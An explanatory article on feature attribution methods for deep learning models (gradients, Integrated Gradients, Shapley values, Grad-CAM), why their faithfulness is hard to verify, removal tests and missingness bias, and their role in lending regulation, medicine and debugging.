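# Why explanations of deep learning models are getting harder to verify

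## What is an attribution, and what would make it correct?

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. During training, a computer works through many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. The trained model then turns each new input into a score. For instance, it might turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for "dog", or a patient's records into a score for the risk of death. The score may be accurate even though nobody can say which parts of the input it depended on. Researchers in explainable AI try to find out, most often by producing an *attribution*, a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, that measure how much that part mattered to one output. Laid over a photograph, the numbers form a heatmap.

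People already use attributions in high-stakes settings. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, intensive care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the applications. Attributions are easy to compute and look at but much harder to check, partly because researchers have never agreed on what would make an attribution correct.

### Why nobody can just read the weights

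A model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where each $x_i$ is a *feature*, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table. In a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, each feature has its own weight. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from this case, where the size of $w_i$ gives the importance of pixel $i$, and then notes that the argument does not carry over to a deep network, whose score is a highly non-linear function of the image. Past the first layer, each weight multiplies a mixture of pixels combined by earlier layers. The network's non-linear steps set that mixture to zero for some images, so the same weight can strongly affect the score for one image and have no effect for another.

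Different weights can also produce exactly the same function. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) pointed out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that training may reach either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on where it started, and that this difference should not change the explanation.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that even linear weights can mislead. Suppose a model has to recover a quantity $Y$ from two measurements: $X_2$, which is unrelated to $Y$, and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds them. It gives $X_2$ a weight of 1, even though $X_2$ alone carries no information about $Y$, because adding $X_2$ cancels the noise in $X_1$. In their more realistic example, a disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but a good model will still use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Although the additive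 model is only a sum of two terms, there are still two answers to whether it uses $X_2$. Raising $x_2$ by one while holding $x_1$ fixed raises the output by one, but if $x_1$ shifts along with $x_2$, as it does in the data, the output stays the same.

### Five ways to compute an attribution

The simplest method is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the network near one image by a linear function and use the weights of that function, which are the derivatives of the score:

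$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large value means that a tiny change to pixel $i$ would move the score a lot.

Occlusion takes a bigger step. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the output at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian but left a ball in view, the network's top label changed to "tennis ball". For a single feature the formula is

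$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x'_i, \dots, x_d)$$

where $x'_i$ is the value that stands in for the missing feature, grey in this case. The full set of stand-in values, $x'$, is the *baseline*.

Integrated Gradients also compares the input with a baseline, but moves between them gradually. Sundararajan and colleagues add up the gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\phi_i = \Bigl[\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(p(\alpha)\bigr)\, d\alpha\Bigr]\,(x_i - x'_i), \qquad p(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$$

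Here $p(\alpha)$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of the score with respect to feature $i$. The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the method divides the whole difference in score among the features. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Add the features one at a time, note how much the score moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. If $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present, this comes to

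$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a version called SHAP, in which $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, so software estimates the sum from a sample for most models.

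Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for image networks, works on an inner layer. A convolutional network passes a picture through banks of filters, and each filter $k$ produces a small grid $A^k$ recording where in the picture its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each grid a single weight, the average gradient over its $Z$ cells, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

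$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph.

Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all need some stand-in for absent features, and the attribution depends on it. Sarpong and Commey show this with $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 from the baseline $(0, 0)$, but gives $(0, 1)$ from the baseline $(1, 0)$, because only $x_2$ changes along the path. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases. Common baselines are a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the background frequencies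 of the four letters, and advised asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" With a black image as the baseline, a pixel that is already black gets zero attribution however much the network relies on it, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. In SHAP, the choice of stand-in is part of how $v(S)$ is defined. One can fill in the absent features without regard to the present ones, or condition on the present ones, and the two versions generally give different attributions when features are correlated.

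### Two attributions for one prediction, neither of them wrong

Shrikumar and colleagues also pointed out a tiny network on which the methods disagree. It computes $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, which behaves like an alarm that either of two sensors can set off. Once one sensor is on, the second adds nothing. Suppose both are on, so $x = (1, 1)$, and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. The score is 1 at $x$ and 0 at the baseline.

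At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, well past the point where the function goes flat, so both derivatives are 0. Occluding one feature at a time also gives 0, since $f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1$. Integrated Gradients follows the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the score is $\min(2\alpha, 1)$. Each derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so each integral comes to 0.5. For the Shapley value of $x_1$ there are two orders to consider: arriving first, it lifts the score from 0 to 1, and arriving second, it adds nothing. The average is 0.5, and $x_2$ gets the same. (Grad-CAM does not apply, as this network has no filters.)

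| Method | Attribution | What the numbers establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (0, 0) | A tiny change to the features leaves the score at 1 |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | Setting either feature alone to 0 leaves the score at 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | Along the straight line from the baseline, each feature accounts for half of the rise |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | Averaged over both orders of arrival, each feature adds half a point |

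Every entry in the right-hand column is true, but people make mistakes when they read more into the numbers. Switching both sensors off drops the score to 0, so the gradient's zeros don't mean that the model ignores them. A value of 0.5 also doesn't mean that raising $x_1$ would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of mistake in a clinical-trial study, where researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. That inference is not valid in general. We can't say whether an attribution is correct until someone states what it is supposed to establish about the model.

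Some researchers have written down properties that any good attribution should have and looked for the method that satisfies them. Lundberg and Lee showed that, once $v$ is fixed, only Shapley values meet their three conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its family that treats interchangeable features alike. Counterexamples to their uniqueness claims followed, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four sets of conditions that do single out Integrated Gradients within a defined class of methods.

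These theorems do not conflict, because each considers only a restricted class of methods, but the methods they single out still give different attributions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". Haufe and colleagues accept the theorems' conditions as sanity checks but find no notion of correctness in them. They also call it circular to let an algorithm define the importance it computes, which would leave no way for its attributions to be wrong.

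Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should score above zero only if it is statistically associated with the quantity the model predicts. All the methods above can fail this test on the $X_1 = Y - X_2$ example, except Grad-CAM, which their list leaves out. But the proposal concerns the data as much as the model. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) distinguish a feature's importance to a particular model from its informativeness in the data. They note that the two can differ, since a model may ignore informative features or rely on uninformative ones. Haufe and colleagues have a fair point that doctors and scientists often want to know about the data, but someone auditing a model needs to know what that model does, including what it does badly.

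### Faithful, or merely convincing

Accuracy about the model is usually called *faithfulness*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other.

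Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show that better decisions by users are no evidence that an explanation is faithful. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights coincide with the right answers, yet the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one that a judge reads beside a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

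One way to check a heatmap for a photograph is to see whether it highlights the right object. Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated Grad-CAM partly in this way, with a "pointing game" that counts a hit when the hottest point lies inside the object's outline. This score measures whether the heatmap matches where people see the object. It is evidence about the model only if the model relied on that object, and models also use surroundings. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. A heatmap that highlights areas outside the object may therefore be the more accurate account of what the model used.

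The opposite failure, in which a map highlights pixels that cannot affect the score, is easier to miss. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built an image classifier with a blind strip. They permanently zeroed the weights connecting the lower part of the last filter grids to the rest of the network, so that the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows could not affect the score. The network still learned its task, and the right label was among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for an unmasked version. They then made 200 pictures that each held two animals of the same kind, one of them mostly or wholly in the blind strip. Grad-CAM still put heat in the strip, which looks reasonable to a viewer because an animal of the right species is there. The strip's share of the map, as a ratio of Euclidean norms, averaged about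 22%.

Grad-CAM makes this error because its formula uses one weight $\alpha_k$ for each grid. If a filter for fur gets a positive weight because of the upper animal, the same weight multiplies the filter's response to the fur at the bottom. HiResCAM, a variant that weights each cell separately, highlighted nothing in the strip, but it left 61% of the picture blank when only 24% could not affect the network's output.

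Looking more closely at a heatmap does not help much in judging whether it is correct. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output. An edge detector can also highlight the parts of a picture that seem relevant to the predicted class.

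Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure an attribution method's degree of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of input, and to ask whether it is faithful enough to be useful there. A strict yes-or-no standard would fail every method, because an explanation loses information when it simplifies, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did.

### Why there is no answer key

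Researchers could easily measure how faithful an attribution is if they had the correct one to compare it with. However, Gevaert and colleagues note that no ground truth exists in the form of "perfect" scores. This is true of any natural model, meaning one that developers trained on real data for ordinary use. Anyone who has the model can inspect every weight and intermediate value, but none of those numbers is an importance score. Researchers need an attribution method to turn them into importance scores, and that method is what they are testing.

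People cannot supply the missing scores either. An outline around the dog marks what the model ought to use, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human grading, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They remove the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure how the model's score changes, though which method does best can depend on the version of the test. They also build special models, like the one with the blind strip, whose workings they partly know.

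Suppose a heatmap over a mammogram highlights tissue that a radiologist knows is healthy. The model may have learned a bad cue, or it may have learned a good one that the attribution method failed to show correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that none of the empirical tests they could think of could distinguish these two possibilities from each other, or from a third, in which the model is reacting to changes the test itself made to the image.

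## Why does checking explanations matter more as models grow and spread?

An attribution that nobody acts on can be wrong without hurting anyone. The case for checking attributions depends on what people do with them, and researchers usually put it in a sentence or two. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, for instance, write that deep learning models are hard to interpret and that the difficulty grows as the models get larger and more people adopt them. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

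1. The larger a model is, the less anyone can learn about its behaviour by inspecting it directly.
2. People who need to know why a model gave an output therefore rely more on explanations.
3. Models now work on many kinds of data and feed into many kinds of decision, so more people are in that position.
4. A wrong explanation misleads the people who rely on it.
5. If people act on explanations that could mislead them, someone should measure whether the explanations are correct.

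The first four premises are empirical, and each could be true in one industry and false in another. The fifth is a judgement about what people ought to do. Together they support the conclusion that measuring correctness matters more than it used to, but not the separate claim that measuring it is getting harder.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Nobody can tell which inputs matter by reading the weights of even a small deep network, so a network a thousand times larger may be no worse in this respect. The bigger change is from a model that people can read to one that they can't, and lenders are now making it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how lenders have extended their methods from scorecards and other simple algorithms to complex machine learning models. A scorecard adds up points for each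 item on an application, so the lender can see which items lost the applicant the most points. With a neural network, the lender needs software to work that out.

Premise 2 holds for lenders because the law requires them to give reasons. Where no such law exists, people may judge a model by its accuracy on past cases and never look at an explanation. Premise 4 also has exceptions, since people may ignore a wrong explanation or notice that it is wrong. A correctly computed attribution can also mislead, as the near-zero Shapley values did in the clinical-trial study.

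### Four meanings of "harder to verify"

Someone who says that explanations are getting harder to verify might mean any of four things.

Checking explanations may take more computing time as models grow. In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) compared ways of explaining models that work on networks of linked items. They left out one method, based on Shapley values, because it needed more than ten minutes per item on their hardware.

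The test's result may be weaker evidence about the explanation. If a tester blanks out part of a photograph, the model may respond to how strange the altered picture looks as much as to the missing part. Retraining the model on pictures altered this way reduces that problem, but then the tester is studying a different model.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the same attribution can be read as making different claims. One person can read it as a prediction of how the score will change when each feature changes, and another as a ranking of the features or just a way to pick out the top few. Even a plain list of important features is ambiguous, because it could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they would be enough to produce it on their own.

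Finally, people may be less able to notice errors in explanations. If a model labels a photograph "dog" and the heatmap highlights the sofa, a viewer will at least question the heatmap, though it may be right. Few people have such intuitions about a table of factory sensor readings.

The clarity of an explanation's claim, the work needed to test it, and the validity of the test can change independently. Faster computers reduce the time a test takes without making it more valid, and a lender can state exactly what its explanations claim but still find that the claim takes a lot of work to test.

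### Credit: a legal duty to give accurate reasons

The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders in the United States to tell applicants the principal reasons for turning them down. Lenders must also give reasons when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. According to Shanklin and colleagues, these *adverse action notices* are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants improve their record or correct a mistake. An inaccurate notice defeats both purposes. For example, a lender could name a harmless factor when the actual reason was the applicant's sex.

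The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives its official interpretation of the notice rule in *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and may not leave out any principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

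Lenders may choose their own method for picking the reasons, and the CFPB gives two examples. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, which a scorecard provides but a neural network does not. A lender that gets the missing scores from an attribution method can give accurate reasons only if the attributions are accurate.

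In May 2022, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (Circular 2022-03, Federal Register, 2022). It added that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB wrote that explanations computed after the fact, such as attributions, only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models." In a second circular, 2023-03, it explained that "purchasing history" is probably too broad a reason if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of particular spending habits.

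The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still lists both as withdrawn. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought gave general reasons, including reducing compliance burdens and cutting back enforcement. He identified no specific error in either circular and called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

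Lenders must still give applicants the same notice. Circular 2022-03 was a statement of policy that created no legal duties, and the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation remain in force. The CFPB's 2026 changes to the regulation removed the "effects test" for discrimination, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programs, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues note that the changes left the notice requirement in place. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but the regulator no longer states explicitly that they must be able to validate their explanations.

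A notice can mislead an applicant even when the calculation is correct. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, with an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues describe an invented applicant with four weaknesses that can raise the default-risk score, measured in log-odds. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilization (using a large share of the available credit) add 4 together, but neither adds anything alone.

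| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the risk score if only this factor improves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries, although improving either of the other factors would help more. If the utilization figure is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the right-hand column fixes this case but fails in others. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Improving only one changes nothing, so both would get zero, like the two sensors on the alarm. The regulation does not settle which column identifies the "principal" reasons.

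Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains a broader right. People significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if other EU law doesn't already entitle them to such an explanation. The article does not mention accuracy, but a court might well hold that an inaccurate explanation is not meaningful.

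The right in Article 86 is formally in force, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2, 2027. Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of it. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the postponed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, which are the ones Article 86 covers.

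### Medicine: did the model look at the disease?

A doctor may use a heatmap to decide whether a model's diagnosis rests on medical evidence. Suppose a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray because of a marker that one hospital prints on its films, but the heatmap highlights a cloudy patch in the lung. The reasoning looks sound, so the doctor trusts the model more than it deserves. If instead the model uses the cloudy patch but the heatmap highlights healthy tissue, the doctor rejects a good diagnosis.

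The first mistake could happen simply because two lesions on the same scan look alike. Grad-CAM might highlight one that the model never used because it resembles the other, as happened with the animals in the blind-strip experiment.

Later tests can show whether the patient had pneumonia, but neither those tests nor outlines drawn by radiologists can show whether the heatmap was right. A hospital could therefore collect years of evidence about a model's accuracy and still have no evidence about whether its explanations are right.

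This is also an argument for ignoring the heatmaps and relying on the accuracy record. But a model can have a good record because it relies on a printed marker, which predicts pneumonia very well until the hospital changes how it labels its films.

### Debugging: finding a spurious feature

The printed marker is a *spurious feature*, meaning it correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Singh and colleagues note that developers widely use heatmaps during training to look for such features.

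Developers can check an explanation in ways that patients and loan applicants can't. If the heatmap highlights the marker, a developer can cover the marker on some existing scans and see whether the predictions change, or retrain the model on scans without markers and see whether the errors stop. The developer only needs the heatmap to decide what to test, and if it is wrong, will probably find out after wasting some time. A heatmap that misses the marker does more damage, because the developer sees nothing suspicious and stops looking. Larger models cost more to retrain, so developers can afford fewer of these experiments as models grow.

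A heatmap that highlights too much is no better for this purpose, and common tests may not penalise it. Singh and colleagues compared two heatmaps for one image from a synthetic dataset. One marked about 25% of the image as relevant and the other about 89%, and in both cases the marked pixels alone were enough for the right prediction. When they revealed pixels in order of importance, the heatmaps scored 0.981 and 0.986, where higher is better. When they deleted pixels in that order, both scored 0.118. Their own metric, which subtracts the fraction of the image a heatmap marks, gave scores of 0.617 and -0.019.

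Singh and colleagues say the model clearly does not use some of the extra pixels in the larger heatmap. The prediction test does not establish this, because a model can use more pixels than it needs. But a map that covers 89% of the picture gives little help to a developer looking for one small marker, whatever its score.

### What gets a score in different kinds of data

So far most of the examples have been pictures and loan applications. As models spread to other data, attributions have to score other kinds of feature:

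| Data | What counts as a feature | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | A pixel or a patch of pixels | Part of a dog's ear |
| Text | A word, part of a word or a sentence | "Not" in a film review |
| Table | A column or a group of related columns | Credit utilization |
| Time series | One variable's value at one time step | Heart rate at 3 a.m. |
| Graph | A property of a node, or an edge between two nodes | A citation from one paper to another |

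The number of features varies widely. A short loan application may have fewer than about 20, the limit for computing exact Shapley values. A record of ten vital signs, taken every hour for two days, has 480.

In a time series, the evidence may lie in a change between readings, and then no single reading contains it. Suppose a hospital alarm works on six hourly heart rates, 70, 70, 70, 110, 110 and 110, and its score is the largest jump from one hour to the next:

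$$f(x) = \max_t |x_t - x_{t-1}| = 40$$

A tester might check whether the fourth reading matters by deleting it and filling the gap with the reading before it. The series becomes 70, 70, 70, 70, 110, 110. The jump has moved an hour later, and the score is still 40. Doing the same to any other single reading leaves the series unchanged. By this test every reading has zero importance, even though the score depends only on the readings. The score falls to 0 only when the tester has overwritten all three later readings.

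The gradient gives a different result for the same alarm. Its size is 1 for the third and fourth readings, on either side of the jump, and 0 for the rest. The alarm uses the difference between those two readings, so adding 20 to every reading would leave the score unchanged. A list with one number per reading has no entry for that difference, and someone looking at it could reasonably conclude that the alarm responds to the heart rate at those two hours.

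Graphs raise a similar problem. In Cora, one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, each node is a document, each edge is a citation, and the model predicts the document's subject. In each layer of a graph neural network, every node receives information from its neighbours, so after two layers the prediction for a document can depend on another document two citations away. The network multiplies the weights of the two edges that this information crosses.

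In the simplest version, the score is $f = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the two edges and both equal 1. Removing either edge lowers the score from 1 to 0, and so does removing both. If the attributions $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are supposed to predict these drops by addition, they have to satisfy

$$\phi_a = 1, \qquad \phi_b = 1, \qquad \phi_a + \phi_b = 1$$

which is impossible. Wang and colleagues measure this kind of failure by the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual change,

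$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top \epsilon - (f(x) - f(x - \epsilon))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount subtracted from the input. If the three removals are equally likely, the best possible attribution gives each edge 2/3. Its average error is 1/9, and it is wrong about all three removals.

Wang and colleagues proved more generally that, in a common type of graph network with fixed edges, the score is exactly linear in the node properties within some region around the input, so attributions can describe it perfectly there. They also proved that when the node properties are fixed and the network has more than one graph layer, the score is not linear in the edges, even in a small region.

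Some methods return a small piece of the graph as the explanation instead of scoring edges separately. For the explanation to be faithful, the model should at least give the same output for the piece as for the whole graph. Wang and colleagues found that these methods usually don't guarantee this. One popular method looks for the piece that maximizes the predicted label's probability, regardless of what that probability was for the full graph.

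Shanklin and colleagues' own method fits a simple model with separate terms for neighbours one step away, two steps away and so on. By their measure, it was up to a thousand times more accurate than earlier methods. This is good evidence that explanations of graph networks can improve a lot, though the comparison favours the new method because they designed it to minimise the same error they measured. Azzolin and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, are more pessimistic and question whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for graph networks.

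Wang and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients, which has a reputation for faithfulness on images, was less faithful on graphs. A developer who moves from photographs to citation networks therefore has to test the method again, using a test suited to graph edges.

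## What does removing the important features show?

If a heatmap marks the pixels that a model relied on, then removing those pixels should change the model's output, and removing the others should not. Most tests of attributions build on this idea. A *removal test* replaces features with a baseline in the order an attribution ranks them, and records how the output changes. Nobody has to decide beforehand which pixels the model ought to use, so a heatmap isn't penalized for highlighting the leaf under a butterfly if the model relied on the leaf.

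The difficulty is that a tester can only remove a pixel from a photograph by replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement can affect the result as much as the attribution does.

### How the tests work

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two versions that have become standard for images. *Deletion* has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
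2. Replace the top few per cent with a baseline, such as grey.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the probability it gives to its original label.
4. Replace the next few per cent, and continue until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

If the attribution ranks the most important pixels first, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. *Insertion* starts from the baseline image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

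Write $u$ for the ranking, $u_{1:i}$ for its first $i$ features, and $\Pi(x, S)$ for the input $x$ with the features in $S$ replaced by the baseline. As before, $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. If the tester replaces one feature at a time, the areas are approximately

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\bigr), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(\Pi(x, N \setminus u_{1:i})\bigr)$$

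Suppose a photograph has four patches, and the model gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9. Replacing the patches one by one in a certain order gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the deletion score, their average, is 0.2. The reverse order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for a score of 0.525. The first ranking is better by this test. Either score is hard to interpret alone, so testers usually include a random ranking for comparison. In *EvalAttAI*, for example, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) replaced pixels in steps of 5% and counted a method as good at deletion only if accuracy fell significantly faster than under random replacement.

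For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a similar pair of scores. Let $r$ be the set of words that an attribution ranks highest, and $m$ the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text $x$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the model becomes less confident without the words. Sufficiency should be low, since a low value means that the words on their own nearly reproduce the prediction. To avoid depending on one cutoff, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

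An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose either of two sensors can set off the alarm, both are on, and $r$ contains only the first. Removing that sensor leaves the alarm ringing, so comprehensiveness is 0, the same score as for a feature that does nothing. Keeping only that sensor also leaves the alarm ringing, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible result for preserving the output. A low comprehensiveness score may therefore mean only that the input contains the same evidence twice. If the alarm instead needs both sensors, both scores are 1, which is ideal for comprehensiveness but very poor for sufficiency.

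Despite this, the scores can separate attributions that look right from those that identify features affecting the output. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which control how the network combines words, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the text. Attention weights agreed better with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with random words at 0.058).

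### A fall in the score has two possible causes

Training does not directly constrain how a model responds to an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one unlike the training data, such as a photograph full of grey patches. When the score falls during a removal test, the model may have lost information it was using, or it may be reacting to the patches.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect might be. They used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on the large photograph collection ImageNet, where it was right 76.68% of the time. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held a lot of useful information.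 This doesn't show that the original network could have used that information, but it does make a fall to 0.5% very weak evidence about which pixels matter.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that as they blacked out random square patches of pictures, ResNet-50's labels drifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ResNet-50 mislabelled a photograph of a flatworm whether they covered the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. Once they had covered a quarter of a picture, the labels were largely unrelated to it. They call this effect *missingness bias*.

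Researchers ran a removal test on four attributions for the same ResNet-50: its own LIME explanation, one for a network with the same design but a different random start, one for a different kind of network, and a random one. Removing the features each attribution marked as important changed the predicted label at roughly the same rate. On this network, the test did not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

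Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical case. A network correctly found a brain tumour on a scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the picture and left the tumour visible. By a removal test, those irrelevant parts would look important. The errors also lean consistently towards "healthy", so averaging over more patients doesn't cancel them out. Sridhar and colleagues measure the lean with a formula from Jain and colleagues,

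$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, P_{\text{clean}}\bigr)$$

where $P_{\text{clean}}$ and $P_{\text{masked}}$ are the shares of inputs that the model assigns to each class before and after masking, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A value of zero is reassuring but not proof. If masking turned as many healthy scans into tumours as tumours into healthy scans, the shares would stay the same and the bias would be zero.

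Comparing an attribution with a random ranking doesn't fully solve this problem, because the resulting pictures may not be equally strange even when the same number of pixels is replaced. An attribution may replace a single solid region, while a random ranking replaces pixels scattered across the image. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that restoring an oval region on a plain background could lead a classifier to predict "balloon". The attribution determines the region's shape, so the shape differs between the methods being compared.

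*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct demonstration that removal scores depend on unnatural inputs. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish full film reviews from reviews without their top-ranked words, and from the top-ranked words alone. They then put a wrapper around the model that returned the model's usual answer for a full review. The wrapper reported a probability of 0 for the label when the top words were removed, and 1 when it was given only those words.

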